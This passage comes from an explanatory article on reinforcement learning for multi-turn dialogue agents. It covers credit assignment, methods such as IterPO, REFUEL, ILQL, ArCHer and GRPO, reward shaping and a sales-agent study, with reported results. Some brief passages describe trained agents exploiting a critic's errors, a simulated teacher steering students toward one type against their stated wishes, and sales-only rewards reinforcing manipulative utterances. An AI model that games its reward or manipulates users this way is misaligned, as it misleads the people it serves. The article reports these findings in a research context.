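3. Train a network to predict these labels from the conversation so far and the utterance. Its predictions are estimates of $Q^\pi$.
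4. Use this network as the reward model in ordinary single-response training, then deploy the new policy and repeat.

The last step uses *GRPO*, a standard training method that samples several responses to the same conversation (eight here), scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The network estimates how the conversation would go after each response, so nobody has to continue it. Developers can therefore reuse the software they already have for training on preferences.

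Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six negotiation tasks, with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on both sides. Besides selling an item on Craigslist and dividing books, hats and balls (Deal or No Deal), the agent had to:

- split a sum of money that both sides lose if they fail to agree (Ultimatum)
- divide camping supplies (CaSiNo)
- agree on a job's salary, days off, workplace, company and position (Job Interview)
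- settle five issues in a joint project, where a deal below the agent's minimum score earns nothing (Alliance)

In each of four rounds, the agent held 400 conversations and then trained on them. The table gives the discounted reward on 100 new scenarios per task, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors for the two main methods.

| Task | Before training | Myopic version | IterPO | Best other method |
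|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Ultimatum | 0.80 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.60 |
| CaSiNo | 0.38 | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.59 |

The myopic version is IterPO with $\gamma = 0$. Since all six tasks give a reward only at the end, every utterance before the final turn gets a label of zero. The myopic agent therefore learns which utterances are likely to close a good deal immediately.

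This makes the comparison a clean test of whether counting later turns helps. It is a weaker test of IterPO against training on human preferences, because a person would probably give some credit to a useful question or a sensible counteroffer, while the myopic version gives none. The tasks also help the myopic version, because in four of them the agent's opening message is scripted and already asks what the other side wants, so the agent doesn't have to learn to ask.

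The small difference on Craigslist makes sense, because the two sides negotiate only a price and making a good immediate offer is most of the task. IterPO did better on three of the four tasks with several things to trade. On the fourth, CaSiNo, the best method was a simpler one that labelled every utterance as good if the conversation ended in agreement and bad if it didn't. CaSiNo had the lowest agreement rate before training, at 66%, so learning to reach any deal may have mattered more there.

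Some of these leads depend on which training round and which model are compared. The table uses the round that gave each method its best result in training. After the fourth round, IterPO scored only 0.51 on Alliance, below the myopic version's 0.55, while its lead on Deal or No Deal grew to 0.70 against 0.36. With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, the two methods were nearly tied on Deal or No Deal (0.38 and 0.39), but IterPO was well ahead on Job Interview (0.40 against 0.27) and Alliance (0.83 against 0.43). Counting later turns seems to help in some complicated negotiations, but it is hard to predict which ones.

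One scenario shows what the agent learned. Two sides had to divide three books, a hat and two balls. The agent valued each book and ball at 2 points and the hat at 0, while the other side mainly wanted the hat. Before training, the two sides agreed on the outline of a deal but kept recalculating their scores, and they had not settled after 11 messages. After four rounds of training, the agent listened to the other side's priorities and proposed keeping the books and one ball. The other side accepted, and each got 8 of a possible 10 points.

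Across 300 pairs of conversations, the trained agent also revealed how much it valued the items less often, in 57% of conversations compared with 71% before training. It used what the other side had said more often, in 91% compared with 83%. The agent learned these tactics from the final reward, without anyone describing them. However, this analysis compared the trained agent only with the untrained one, so the myopic version may have learned some of the same tactics.

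### Looking a few turns ahead

Raters can also make better judgements if they see how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that chatbots seldom ask clarifying questions because raters see only the next response. At that point, an answer that guesses what the user meant looks more complete than a question, which leaves the request unanswered.

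In their alternative, each annotator replies to the model's question, sees the answer that follows, and judges whether it was the one they wanted. Several annotators with different interpretations of the request do this, and the response that satisfies the most people is preferred. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. In the beach example, this rule would correctly favor the question, which satisfies 90% of customers, over the recommendation, which satisfies 60%.

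In their experiments, Zhang, Knox and Choi replaced the annotators with simulated users. They started with real Google searches, many of which had several valid answers, and treated each answer as the one a particular user wanted. Three small language models wrote six candidate questions for each search. The researchers trained one version of each model on rankings from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses, and another on how many users got the right answer after replying to each question. The results are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which penalise both wrong and missing answers.

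| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, before learning from rankings | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, trained on Starling's rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, trained on the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The candidate questions were the same in both cases, so the difference of 4 to 6 points comes from how they were ranked. But Starling is a general-purpose reward model, and one trained on comparisons from this task might have done better. The simulated users also knew the correct answer. The researchers discarded any reply that contained it, but other replies could still have included hints. That may be why asking questions helped so much even with unambiguous searches, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3.

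The models learned less about when to ask. When a version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer, it asked a question 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often but about randomly chosen searches.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by having a simulated user continue the conversation with the model for up to $w$ more turns, then rating the result. The average score over many continuations is a Q-value cut off after $w$ turns. Their reward combines success at the task with a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length, so it doesn't depend only on the outcome.

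In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another first asks about such choices. A judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate code. Both responses scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three more turns, the question scored much higher because it led to a correct program.

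Wu and colleagues also trained models with the same kind of reward but different window lengths $w$. In document editing, looking ahead gave better results than scoring only the immediate response, and longer windows generally helped. They chose a window of two turns because longer simulations require more computation.

The main comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B trained in this way and the same model instructed to ask questions. In mathematics, the best trained version solved 16.5% of problems, compared with 12.5% for the instructed model. On programming tasks, it passed 13.0% of tests, compared with 11.0%. The difference in interactivity score for document editing was much larger, 92 out of 100 compared with 62, but training had rewarded interactivity directly.

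The model also asked more clarifying questions on a task it hadn't trained on, though not always when they were needed. It responded to 53% of ambiguous questions with a clarifying question, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%.

A study with 201 people provides better evidence that the training was useful. Each person wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original one, and people took 10.4% less time. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given. The study didn't include a model trained only on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from looking ahead and how much from the rest of the training.

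### Following the conversation to its end

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, continues each conversation to its end and also addresses the problem of stored histories. The agent first talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, so its own policy produces the state $s$. It then generates two utterances, $a$ and $a'$, and finishes the conversation separately after each. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

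The difference between the two final scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of $Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')$. Training fits the new policy so that

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi'(a' \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}\right) \approx r(s_T) - r(s'_T).$$

The left-hand side measures how much training has shifted probability from $a'$ to $a$. The constant $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves in each round. If $\eta = 1$ and the conversation with $a$ scored one point higher, the target is to multiply the odds of $a$ relative to $a'$ by $e$, or about 2.7.

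Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model that played the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's five-turn conversations with those of the original on 500 test prompts. Four versions, all using the same kind of regression, show the separate effects of the two changes:

| Earlier messages in training | What training counts | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average |
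|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | last response | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Stored | rest of the conversation | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The agent's own | last response | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The agent's own (REFUEL) | rest of the conversation | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change added nearly 3 points to the average, and both together added 5. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the exact gains are uncertain. The pattern by turn is still informative, since training on the last response of stored conversations gave the best first response but one of the worst results by turn five.

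The agent's earlier answers can matter even when they don't affect what the user says. In another test, the user's messages came from a dataset and stayed the same whatever the agent said. REFUEL still beat the original model 79.6% of the time on one dataset, while a model trained on the last response of stored conversations beat it 70.4% of the time. REFUEL probably did better because the agent had learned to continue from its own earlier answers.

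Shani and colleagues replace the numerical score with a comparison between two complete conversations that start from the same situation. Their method, MTPO, trains the agent to produce conversations that a judge would prefer to those from its own current policy. This avoids assuming that all conversations can be ranked on a single scale of quality. In theory, the training converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, apart from an adjustment for staying close to the original model.

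The test used a simulated teacher who had to explain a topic to a student without knowing whether the student preferred discussion, lectures or hands-on work. Gemini Ultra, then Google's most capable model, provided the comparisons for training.

The researchers used two kinds of single-turn baseline. In one, the judge compared two responses by their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. In the other, the researchers continued the lesson to its end after each response, and the judge compared the results. A smaller judge model preferred ordinary reinforcement learning on whole conversations to these baselines in 60% and 59% of cases, respectively. It preferred the best version of MTPO to them in 65% and 63%.

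The two baselines were practically tied, so letting the judge see the continuations gave no advantage. Shani and colleagues suggest that the continuations became misleading as training changed the teacher's behaviour. This fits the policy improvement theorem, which uses the Q-values of the current policy, so they must be estimated again as the policy changes. IterPO and REFUEL collect new conversations between rounds for this reason.

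The results also depended on model size. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, whole-conversation training with a numerical score beat the first baseline 55% of the time for a 770-million-parameter teacher and 82% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter one. Both models were small even for 2024, and the experiment measured Gemini's judgment of the lessons rather than whether a student learned from them.

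A second task had a clear outcome, the price at which a simulated dealer sold a car. MTPO used preferences between conversations and reached an average reward of 57.1, close to the 58.4 that standard reinforcement learning achieved with the actual prices. So comparisons of whole conversations can work nearly as well as numerical rewards.

Later methods combine these ideas. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) compares single utterances by continuing simulated coaching sessions, and trains both the coach and the simulated patient. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains caregiver agents on a signal for each turn and another for the whole conversation. It puts the two on a comparable scale before combining them.

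### The case for judging single utterances

Per-utterance labels take much less work to collect. An annotator can compare two responses in a minute or so, while a final reward requires a complete conversation. REFUEL needs two complete continuations for each training example, with a person or a simulator playing the user in both. A dataset of single-response comparisons needs no simulator and can be reused to train many models.

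Comparisons between utterances can also be much less noisy than outcomes. Suppose one utterance leads to a booking 60% of the time and another 55% of the time. A developer would need to finish roughly 800 conversations after each to distinguish them reliably by their outcomes. If raters recognised the better utterance 70% of the time, about 20 comparisons would give similar confidence. But raters may agree on the wrong answer, as in the beach example, and then more comparisons only make the model more confident in it.

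Judging single utterances works well when the judge knows what should happen next. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested this on a task in which an agent had to work out what an ambiguous phrase referred to, which required between zero and three questions. A model trained to imitate an oracle's decision at every turn earned an average reward of 0.938, compared with 0.918 for a model trained with ArCHer, the two-level reinforcement learning method described earlier.

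The gap was much larger in the difficult cases. When two questions were necessary, the imitating model asked the right number before answering 89% of the time, compared with 65% for ArCHer. When three were necessary, the figures were 67% and 34%. The oracle's labels already took later turns into account, so the imitating model didn't have to learn the value of a second or third question from the final reward. Few real conversations have such an oracle, but an expert could provide similar labels in a narrow task with clear rules.

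Reviewing each utterance also lets a person reject one that is false or manipulative, even if it would have led to a sale. This is part of the safety case for short horizons. Training with a reward based only on sales would reinforce the same utterance.

A developer could combine the two approaches, using human preferences to teach accuracy and tone, then final outcomes to teach the agent when to ask a question and when to make an offer. The relative weight of the two matters, because a strong preference for answers that look complete could still keep the agent from asking a question that would lead to a better outcome.

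### What two laboratory reports disclosed in 2026

Two reports on the Step-Audio family of speech models describe training on multi-turn dialogues, but both methods score single responses. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model that compares the policy's response with a reference response to the same dialogue history. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also describes scoring responses against references, in training that mixes multi-turn dialogues with single-turn prompts.

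In the later report, some scoring criteria cover consistency with earlier messages, so training can penalise a response that contradicts what the user said before. It is much easier to judge how well a response fits earlier messages than how it will affect the rest of the conversation, because the earlier messages are already in the transcript. A question that would help three turns later gets no extra credit under this kind of scoring unless the reward model happens to predict its value.

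## How one final reward trains many earlier utterances

Suppose the travel agent holds four practice conversations with the same simulated customer, who opens each one by asking for a week away in October.

| Conversation | First utterance | What happened next | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | asks what the customer enjoys | recommends Vienna, and the customer accepts | 1 |
| B | recommends a hiking trip | the customer refuses and leaves | 0 |
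| C | asks what the customer enjoys | recommends a walking tour despite the bad knees, and the customer leaves | 0 |
| D | remarks on the October weather | asks what the customer enjoys and recommends Vienna, and the customer accepts | 1 |

A person reading these transcripts can see that the question helped, the remark about the weather did nothing, and the mistake in C was the walking tour, but the four rewards contain none of this information. Working out how much each utterance contributed to the final reward is called *credit assignment*.

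GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems, makes no attempt to separate the utterances. It compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so conversations A and D get an *advantage* of +1, and B and C get −1. Every token the agent wrote gets the advantage of its conversation, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. Training therefore reinforces the remark about the weather as strongly as the recommendation of Vienna, and discourages the useful question in C as strongly as the walking tour.

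These mistakes cancel out over enough conversations. If the remark has no effect, it appears about as often in losing conversations as in winning ones, while the question appears more often in winning ones. The method's updates are therefore roughly right on average, but very noisy.

The noise grows with the length of the conversation. Let $g_t$ be the change in the model's parameters that would make utterance $t$ more likely. GRPO's update from one conversation of $n$ utterances is proportional to $A\sum_t g_t$. In any given state the $g_t$ average to zero, because making some utterances more likely makes others less likely. The cross terms therefore vanish, and since $A^2 = 1$ in this example,

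$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|A\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t\|^2 = n\sigma^2,$$

if each utterance contributes the same amount $\sigma^2$. If only one utterance affects the result, the useful part of the update stays the same size as $n$ grows, while the random part grows like $\sqrt{n}$. A 40-utterance conversation then needs about ten times as many samples as a four-utterance one for equal accuracy. Zhou and colleagues met this problem with PPO, an older method that also discards its conversations after using them. On the game Twenty Questions, PPO improved steadily only with at least 1,024 new games per update.

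If all four conversations fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ conversations in a group have the same result is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, that is 66% for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time and under 1% for one that succeeds half the time. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with GRPO-style credit in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. In their training logs, 39% of groups for an 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for a 14-billion-parameter model had the same result in every conversation.

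Groups with nearly uniform rewards have a different problem, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. If one conversation in eight succeeds, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. One lucky conversation can then strongly reinforce everything the agent said in it.

### Predicting the result partway through

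A simple remedy is the regression that Iterative Policy Optimization, described earlier, uses to score utterances. Training minimises the squared error between the network's prediction and the return that followed:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_\theta(s_t, a_t) - G_t)^2\big].$$

The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average return, so the network estimates the Q-function of whichever policy produced the conversations.

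The credit for an utterance is then its advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better it is than what the policy usually says in that state. In conversation C, the question can get positive credit because customers who answer it usually book. The walking tour gets negative credit because it lowered a good chance of a booking.

Four conversations are far too few to give reliable averages. The agent made the remark about the weather only once, and that conversation succeeded, so the remark's observed average is 1. But a network can pool thousands of similar conversations, including old ones, and the remark's average will fall as more of them fail.

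Regression has a more lasting weakness, which is that it judges an utterance by how past agents followed it up. Suppose that recommending a city break at once succeeded 50% of the time in some stored conversations. Other agents asked what the customer enjoyed, but only 30% of them used the answer, and these succeeded 90% of the time. The other 70% ignored the answer and succeeded 20% of the time. Asking has an average return of

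$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41,$$

so regression favours the immediate recommendation, although asking and then using the answer would succeed 90% of the time. Collecting new conversations after each improvement can fix this, but only if the agent still asks often enough to discover that its follow-ups have improved.

### Implicit Language Q-Learning

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, address this weakness without collecting any new conversations. Their method, ILQL, is the one Hong, Levine and Dragan used for the travel agent. It trains two estimates, each of which helps to correct the other:

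$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big], \qquad L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[L_\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\big].$$

In the first equation, $s'$ is the next state. The target for $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of $s'$, rather than the return that actually followed. Using an estimate in the target like this is called *bootstrapping*. The reward is zero until the end, so information about the outcome moves backwards through the conversation one step at a time as training repeats.

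The second equation uses a lopsided squared error:

$$L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases}\tau u^2 & \text{if } u > 0\\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & \text{if } u < 0.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, training penalises $V$ equally for being above or below an action's Q-value, so $V$ is the average Q-value of the actions in the data. With a higher $\tau$, training penalises $V$ more for being below than for being above, so $V$ moves towards the Q-value of the best action in the data. In the example above, the state after the customer's answer has a value of 0.41 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.76 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.88 at $\tau = 0.99$. At the two higher settings, asking has a higher value than recommending immediately.

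The lopsided error uses only actions that appear in the data. Taking the highest Q-value over all possible actions would be risky, because the network would have to estimate the value of things nobody in the data said, and the maximum would tend to pick its worst overestimates. The lopsided error also applies only to the agent's choices, while $Q$ still averages over the customers' replies, so a bad recommendation that one easygoing customer happened to accept doesn't get a high value.

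To produce text, ILQL starts with a language model $\pi_0$ that imitates the stored conversations and adjusts its probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))}.$$

Each action is a token. If two tokens are equally likely under $\pi_0$ and have advantages of 0.2 and −0.2, then $\beta = 4$ changes their probabilities to 83% and 17%. With $\beta = 0$, the agent imitates the data. An extra training term lowers the Q-values of tokens that don't appear in the data, since $\pi_0$ still gives many of them a small probability. The method uses three networks in training and two when it runs, and training took about twice as long as ordinary imitation.

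Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the agent asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point for every turn until a separate model can identify the picture. On the standard game, ILQL and plain imitation scored about the same, −5.21 and −5.25, because the people in the data already played well. The researchers then took away two points each time the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". Imitation scored −10.85, imitation of only the best games −7.48, a method that estimates the values of the data without repeated improvement −5.91, and ILQL −5.57. This is a fair test of credit assignment because the agent had to work out which of its questions would lead to a yes-or-no answer, though the delay was only one reply.

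The comparison by Abdulhai and colleagues is less favourable to bootstrapping. In the scores below, 50 is the average of the stored data and 100 is the best possible result.

| Task | Imitating the best examples | Regression on returns | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, with position shown | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
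| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Selling a car | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL did better than plain regression on the maze and Wordle, where the language is simple, but worse on all three dialogue tasks. On the car-selling task, it did worse than the data it was trained on. Abdulhai and colleagues think bootstrapping may be harder to scale to complex text. This is plausible because bootstrapping trains each estimate on another estimate, so errors can spread backwards along with the reward. The models were small versions of GPT-2, so the ranking might differ for current models.

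ILQL can combine the opening of one stored conversation with the ending of another, but it can't find a good utterance that nobody made. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the missing utterances. They started with 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. A weak utterance should be easier to spot once the other person's response is known, so a language model read each finished conversation and suggested better utterances at points along the way. Another model wrote how the conversation might have continued, and a third assigned the reward.

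Training on the expanded data with ILQL gave an average reward of 0.85 with simulated donors. Imitating the best quarter of the same data gave 0.51, so most of the benefit came from how the agent learned from the new conversations. With 15 real people, ILQL averaged 0.57 and imitation 0.35. But GPT-3.5, when only prompted to choose among persuasion strategies, reached 0.51 with real people, and with so few participants ILQL's lead of 0.06 could easily be chance.

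### A critic for utterances and a policy for tokens

ArCHer, the two-level method described earlier, shortens the path that the reward has to travel by estimating values only for complete utterances. Its training loop works as follows:

1. The agent holds new conversations and adds them to a store that also contains conversations from its earlier policies.
2. A critic learns $Q(s,a)$ for whole utterances with the same kind of bootstrapped target as ILQL. It learns $V(s)$ by averaging $Q$ over new utterances that the current policy generates in the stored states.
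3. The policy generates utterances in stored states, the critic gives each one an advantage, and every token in the utterance gets that number:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{L} A(s, a)\,\log \pi_\phi(a^i \mid s, a^{1:i-1})\Big].$$

Here $a^i$ is the $i$th of the utterance's $L$ tokens. The last step needs no replies, because the critic has learned from stored conversations what outcomes such utterances tend to lead to. The formula resembles GRPO's, but it assigns credit to each utterance separately, so a useless remark and a good recommendation in the same conversation can get different credit.

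Zhou and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in estimating advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times larger for a token-level critic than for an utterance-level one. For utterances of $L = 64$ tokens and $\gamma = 0.95$, that factor is 7.6.

On Twenty Questions, with a hidden word from a list of 157 and a penalty of 1 for each question, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to get its average score just above −17. ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000, and the paper bases its claim of a hundredfold improvement on this comparison. A score of −17 is modest, since plain imitation reached −16.8 in the paper's separate tests on stored games. More usefully, ArCHer ended up well ahead of the earlier methods on all four of the harder tasks, which included Twenty Questions and a simulated shopping site.

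The policy can also learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on stored games, with no new ones to correct the critic, the standard policy update scored −20, the worst score the game allows. A more cautious update, which only reweights utterances already in the data, scored −14.1. So the critic was useful for choosing among things people had said, but not for judging utterances far from the data.

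### Replaying a conversation from the middle

Another way to isolate one utterance's effect is to keep everything before it the same. REFUEL, Gao and colleagues' method, generates two utterances from the same point in a conversation and finishes the conversation after each. Earlier influences, such as an easy customer or a lucky opening, affect both results equally and cancel out when the results are compared.

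REFUEL can do without a critic because of a convenient cancellation. If training maximises the Q-value minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi$, the best new policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

This has the same form as ILQL's policy. The term $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and calculating it would require summing over every possible utterance. But $Z(s)$ is the same for both utterances, so it cancels when the method subtracts one log-probability from the other. This leaves only the difference in Q-values, which the method estimates from the difference in final rewards.

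If one utterance leads to success 60% of the time and the other 50%, then in a single pair of continuations the better one wins 30% of the time, the worse one wins 20%, and they tie the remaining half. The method therefore needs many pairs, and each pair trains only one turn. Its guarantee also covers only improvements that the current policy might produce by chance, so if the agent never asks about budgets, no pair will include that question.

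Restarting a conversation partway through is easy with a simulated customer, because the program only has to feed in the same partial transcript again. This doesn't work with a real customer, who would remember what was said after that point.

### Adding rewards along the way

The designer can also give the agent small rewards during the conversation, such as 0.05 for each question it asks. This makes learning faster but can change what the agent should do. If success is worth 1 and the agent can ask twenty questions before making an offer, it can earn as much by asking as by succeeding.

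*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, that scores how promising each state is, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Adding up the extra payments from turn $t$ to the end makes all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^{T-t}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t).$$

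If the potential of every finished conversation is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_t)$. The agent's next utterance can't change the state it is already in, so every available utterance loses the same amount. Their ranking therefore stays the same, and so does the best policy.

Suppose the potential is the probability that the agent assigns to the customer's true preference. An agent that asks a question raising this probability from 0.5 to 0.9 receives a shaping reward of 0.4, then loses 0.9 when the conversation ends. An agent that never asks loses 0.5 at the end. With no discount, both agents' shaping rewards total −0.5, so asking brings immediate feedback but no net gain in shaping reward.

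The ideal potential would be the value function. The added reward after each turn would then equal the change in the expected final reward, which is the credit the agent needs. Designers don't normally know the value function, but a rough estimate of it can still reduce the noise. Such an estimate does not help a method that adds up the rewards over a whole conversation and gives every token the total, as GRPO does.

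#### A reward for learning about the user

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a simulated teacher whose students preferred either hands-on activities or lectures and stories. After every reply, a fixed 7-billion-parameter model read the conversation and estimated the probability of each preference. The teacher got a bonus based on $p_t$, the probability assigned to the student's true preference.

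The experiment compared three bonuses with a baseline in which the teacher got only the usual reward at the end. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged pairs of conversations, once for how well the teacher adapted to the student and once for overall quality.

| Bonus for each turn | Won on adapting to the student | Won on overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in $p$ | 75% | 40% |
| Increase in $\log p$ | 74% | 58% |
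| $p$ itself, minus the score for guessing | 63% | 41% |

The teacher that received a bonus for an increase in $p$ learned to ask about the student's preference in its first message. The teacher without a bonus never learned to find out the preference. It still identified the preference better than chance, mainly because some students mentioned it unprompted.

The third bonus isn't potential-based, since it rewards the teacher every turn for knowledge the teacher already has. As the theory predicts, the conversations got longer during training. The bonus for an increase in $\log p$ beat the third bonus in 81% of direct quality comparisons.

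Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher for making the model certain of the student's preference, whether or not the model was right. A teacher can easily do this by steering every student towards one type. The teacher trained this way did very well with hands-on students and badly with the others. In one example, it kept insisting on a hands-on lesson after the student had asked for stories.

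The theorem doesn't strictly cover even the two successful bonuses. Wan and colleagues define them without subtracting the final potential at the end of the lesson, so the increases in $p$ add up to the final probability minus the initial one. This adds a reward for knowing the student's preference by the end of the lesson. The change probably helped in this experiment, because the original reward came from a model that ignored what the individual student wanted. It also means the results don't show how much shaping helps when the final reward already measures the right thing.

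### Hidden concerns in sales calls

The sales agents that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2026 got much more help from the simulator. The agents try to sign up simulated merchants and couriers, each of whom has a background, a manner of speaking (such as hurried or polite) and three to six hidden concerns from a list of 89 for merchants and 78 for couriers. Each concern has conditions that would resolve it and mistakes, such as overpromising, that would make things worse.

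The simulator also keeps a score for the person's willingness to accept and changes it by $\Delta w$ after each of the agent's utterances. Rules limit these changes, so willingness can rise meaningfully only if the agent has made progress on a concern. The person accepts only if willingness is high enough and the agent has dealt with enough of the concerns. The agent sees only the conversation.

In a pilot study, the researchers told untrained agents what the concerns were. Both their initiative and their acceptance rates rose substantially, while giving them 16 attempts without this information helped only a little. The agents apparently could address the concerns but didn't find out what they were. The training method uses this hidden information in two ways.

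**Correcting the credit.** The method starts with GRPO's advantage $A$ for the whole call and adjusts it for each turn with a nonzero $\Delta w$:

$$A_{\text{turn}} = A\, z\, m\, e^{\tau z}, \qquad z = \text{sign}(A\,\Delta w), \qquad m = \frac{|\Delta w|}{\Delta w_{\max}}.$$

Here $m$ compares the change with the largest one in the group of calls. If a turn raised willingness in a successful call, or lowered it in a failed one, then $z = 1$ and the exponential makes the credit larger. If the turn and the outcome disagree, $z = -1$ and the credit changes sign and shrinks. Turns with no change in willingness keep the original $A$. For a change half as large as the maximum, with $\tau = 0.5$ as an illustration, the credit is:

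| | Willingness rose | No change | Willingness fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful call ($A = 1$) | +0.82 | +1 | −0.30 |
| Failed call ($A = -1$) | +0.30 | −1 | −0.82 |

The credit always has the same sign as $\Delta w$, because $A$ multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value. A good answer in a failed call is therefore reinforced. But credit for turns that did not change willingness still depends entirely on the final outcome, and in this example a pointless remark in a successful call gets more credit than a useful answer. If every call in the group ends the same way, $A$ is zero, so all the corrected credit is zero too, however much willingness changed.

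**Learning from a version that knows the concerns.** The researchers run the same language model twice on each utterance the agent wrote. One copy sees only the conversation, and the other also sees the list of concerns. Training moves the probabilities of the uninformed copy towards those of the informed one at every token, by minimising

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, c)\;\big\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

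where $c$ is the list of concerns and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Only the uninformed copy learns from the comparison, and only that version makes calls after training. This supplies feedback for each token even when all the calls in a group fail.

The uninformed copy can't match the informed one exactly. At best, it can average over the concerns that fit the conversation so far, which at least directs it towards likely objections. The informed copy may also set a poor example, because it already knows the concerns and has little reason to ask about them. This may be part of why training on imitation alone produced the pushy agents described earlier.

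The table gives the percentage of simulated people who accepted, with 200 test profiles for each task and three runs of each test.

| Training | Merchants, 4B model | Couriers, 4B model | Merchants, 8B model | Couriers, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 18.5 | 26.2 | 22.2 |
| PPO | 22.3 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 24.8 |
| GRPO | 28.0 | 22.3 | 30.5 | 24.7 |
| Best other method (SEAD) | 32.7 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 33.5 |
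| Full method | 46.3 | 42.0 | 48.5 | 44.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of five large models tested without special training, reached 50.8% with merchants and 43.2% with couriers. So an 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched a far larger one at this narrow task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the people in these tests, which could have raised or lowered its own score.

Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributed to the improvement. For merchants and the smaller model, the full method reached 46.3%. GRPO reached 28.0%, corrected credit without imitation 34.5%, imitation without any reward 38.7%, and imitation with uncorrected GRPO credit 42.2%. Imitating a 32-billion-parameter teacher that saw only the conversation gave 32.8%, about six points less than imitating the informed copy, the small model that knew the concerns.

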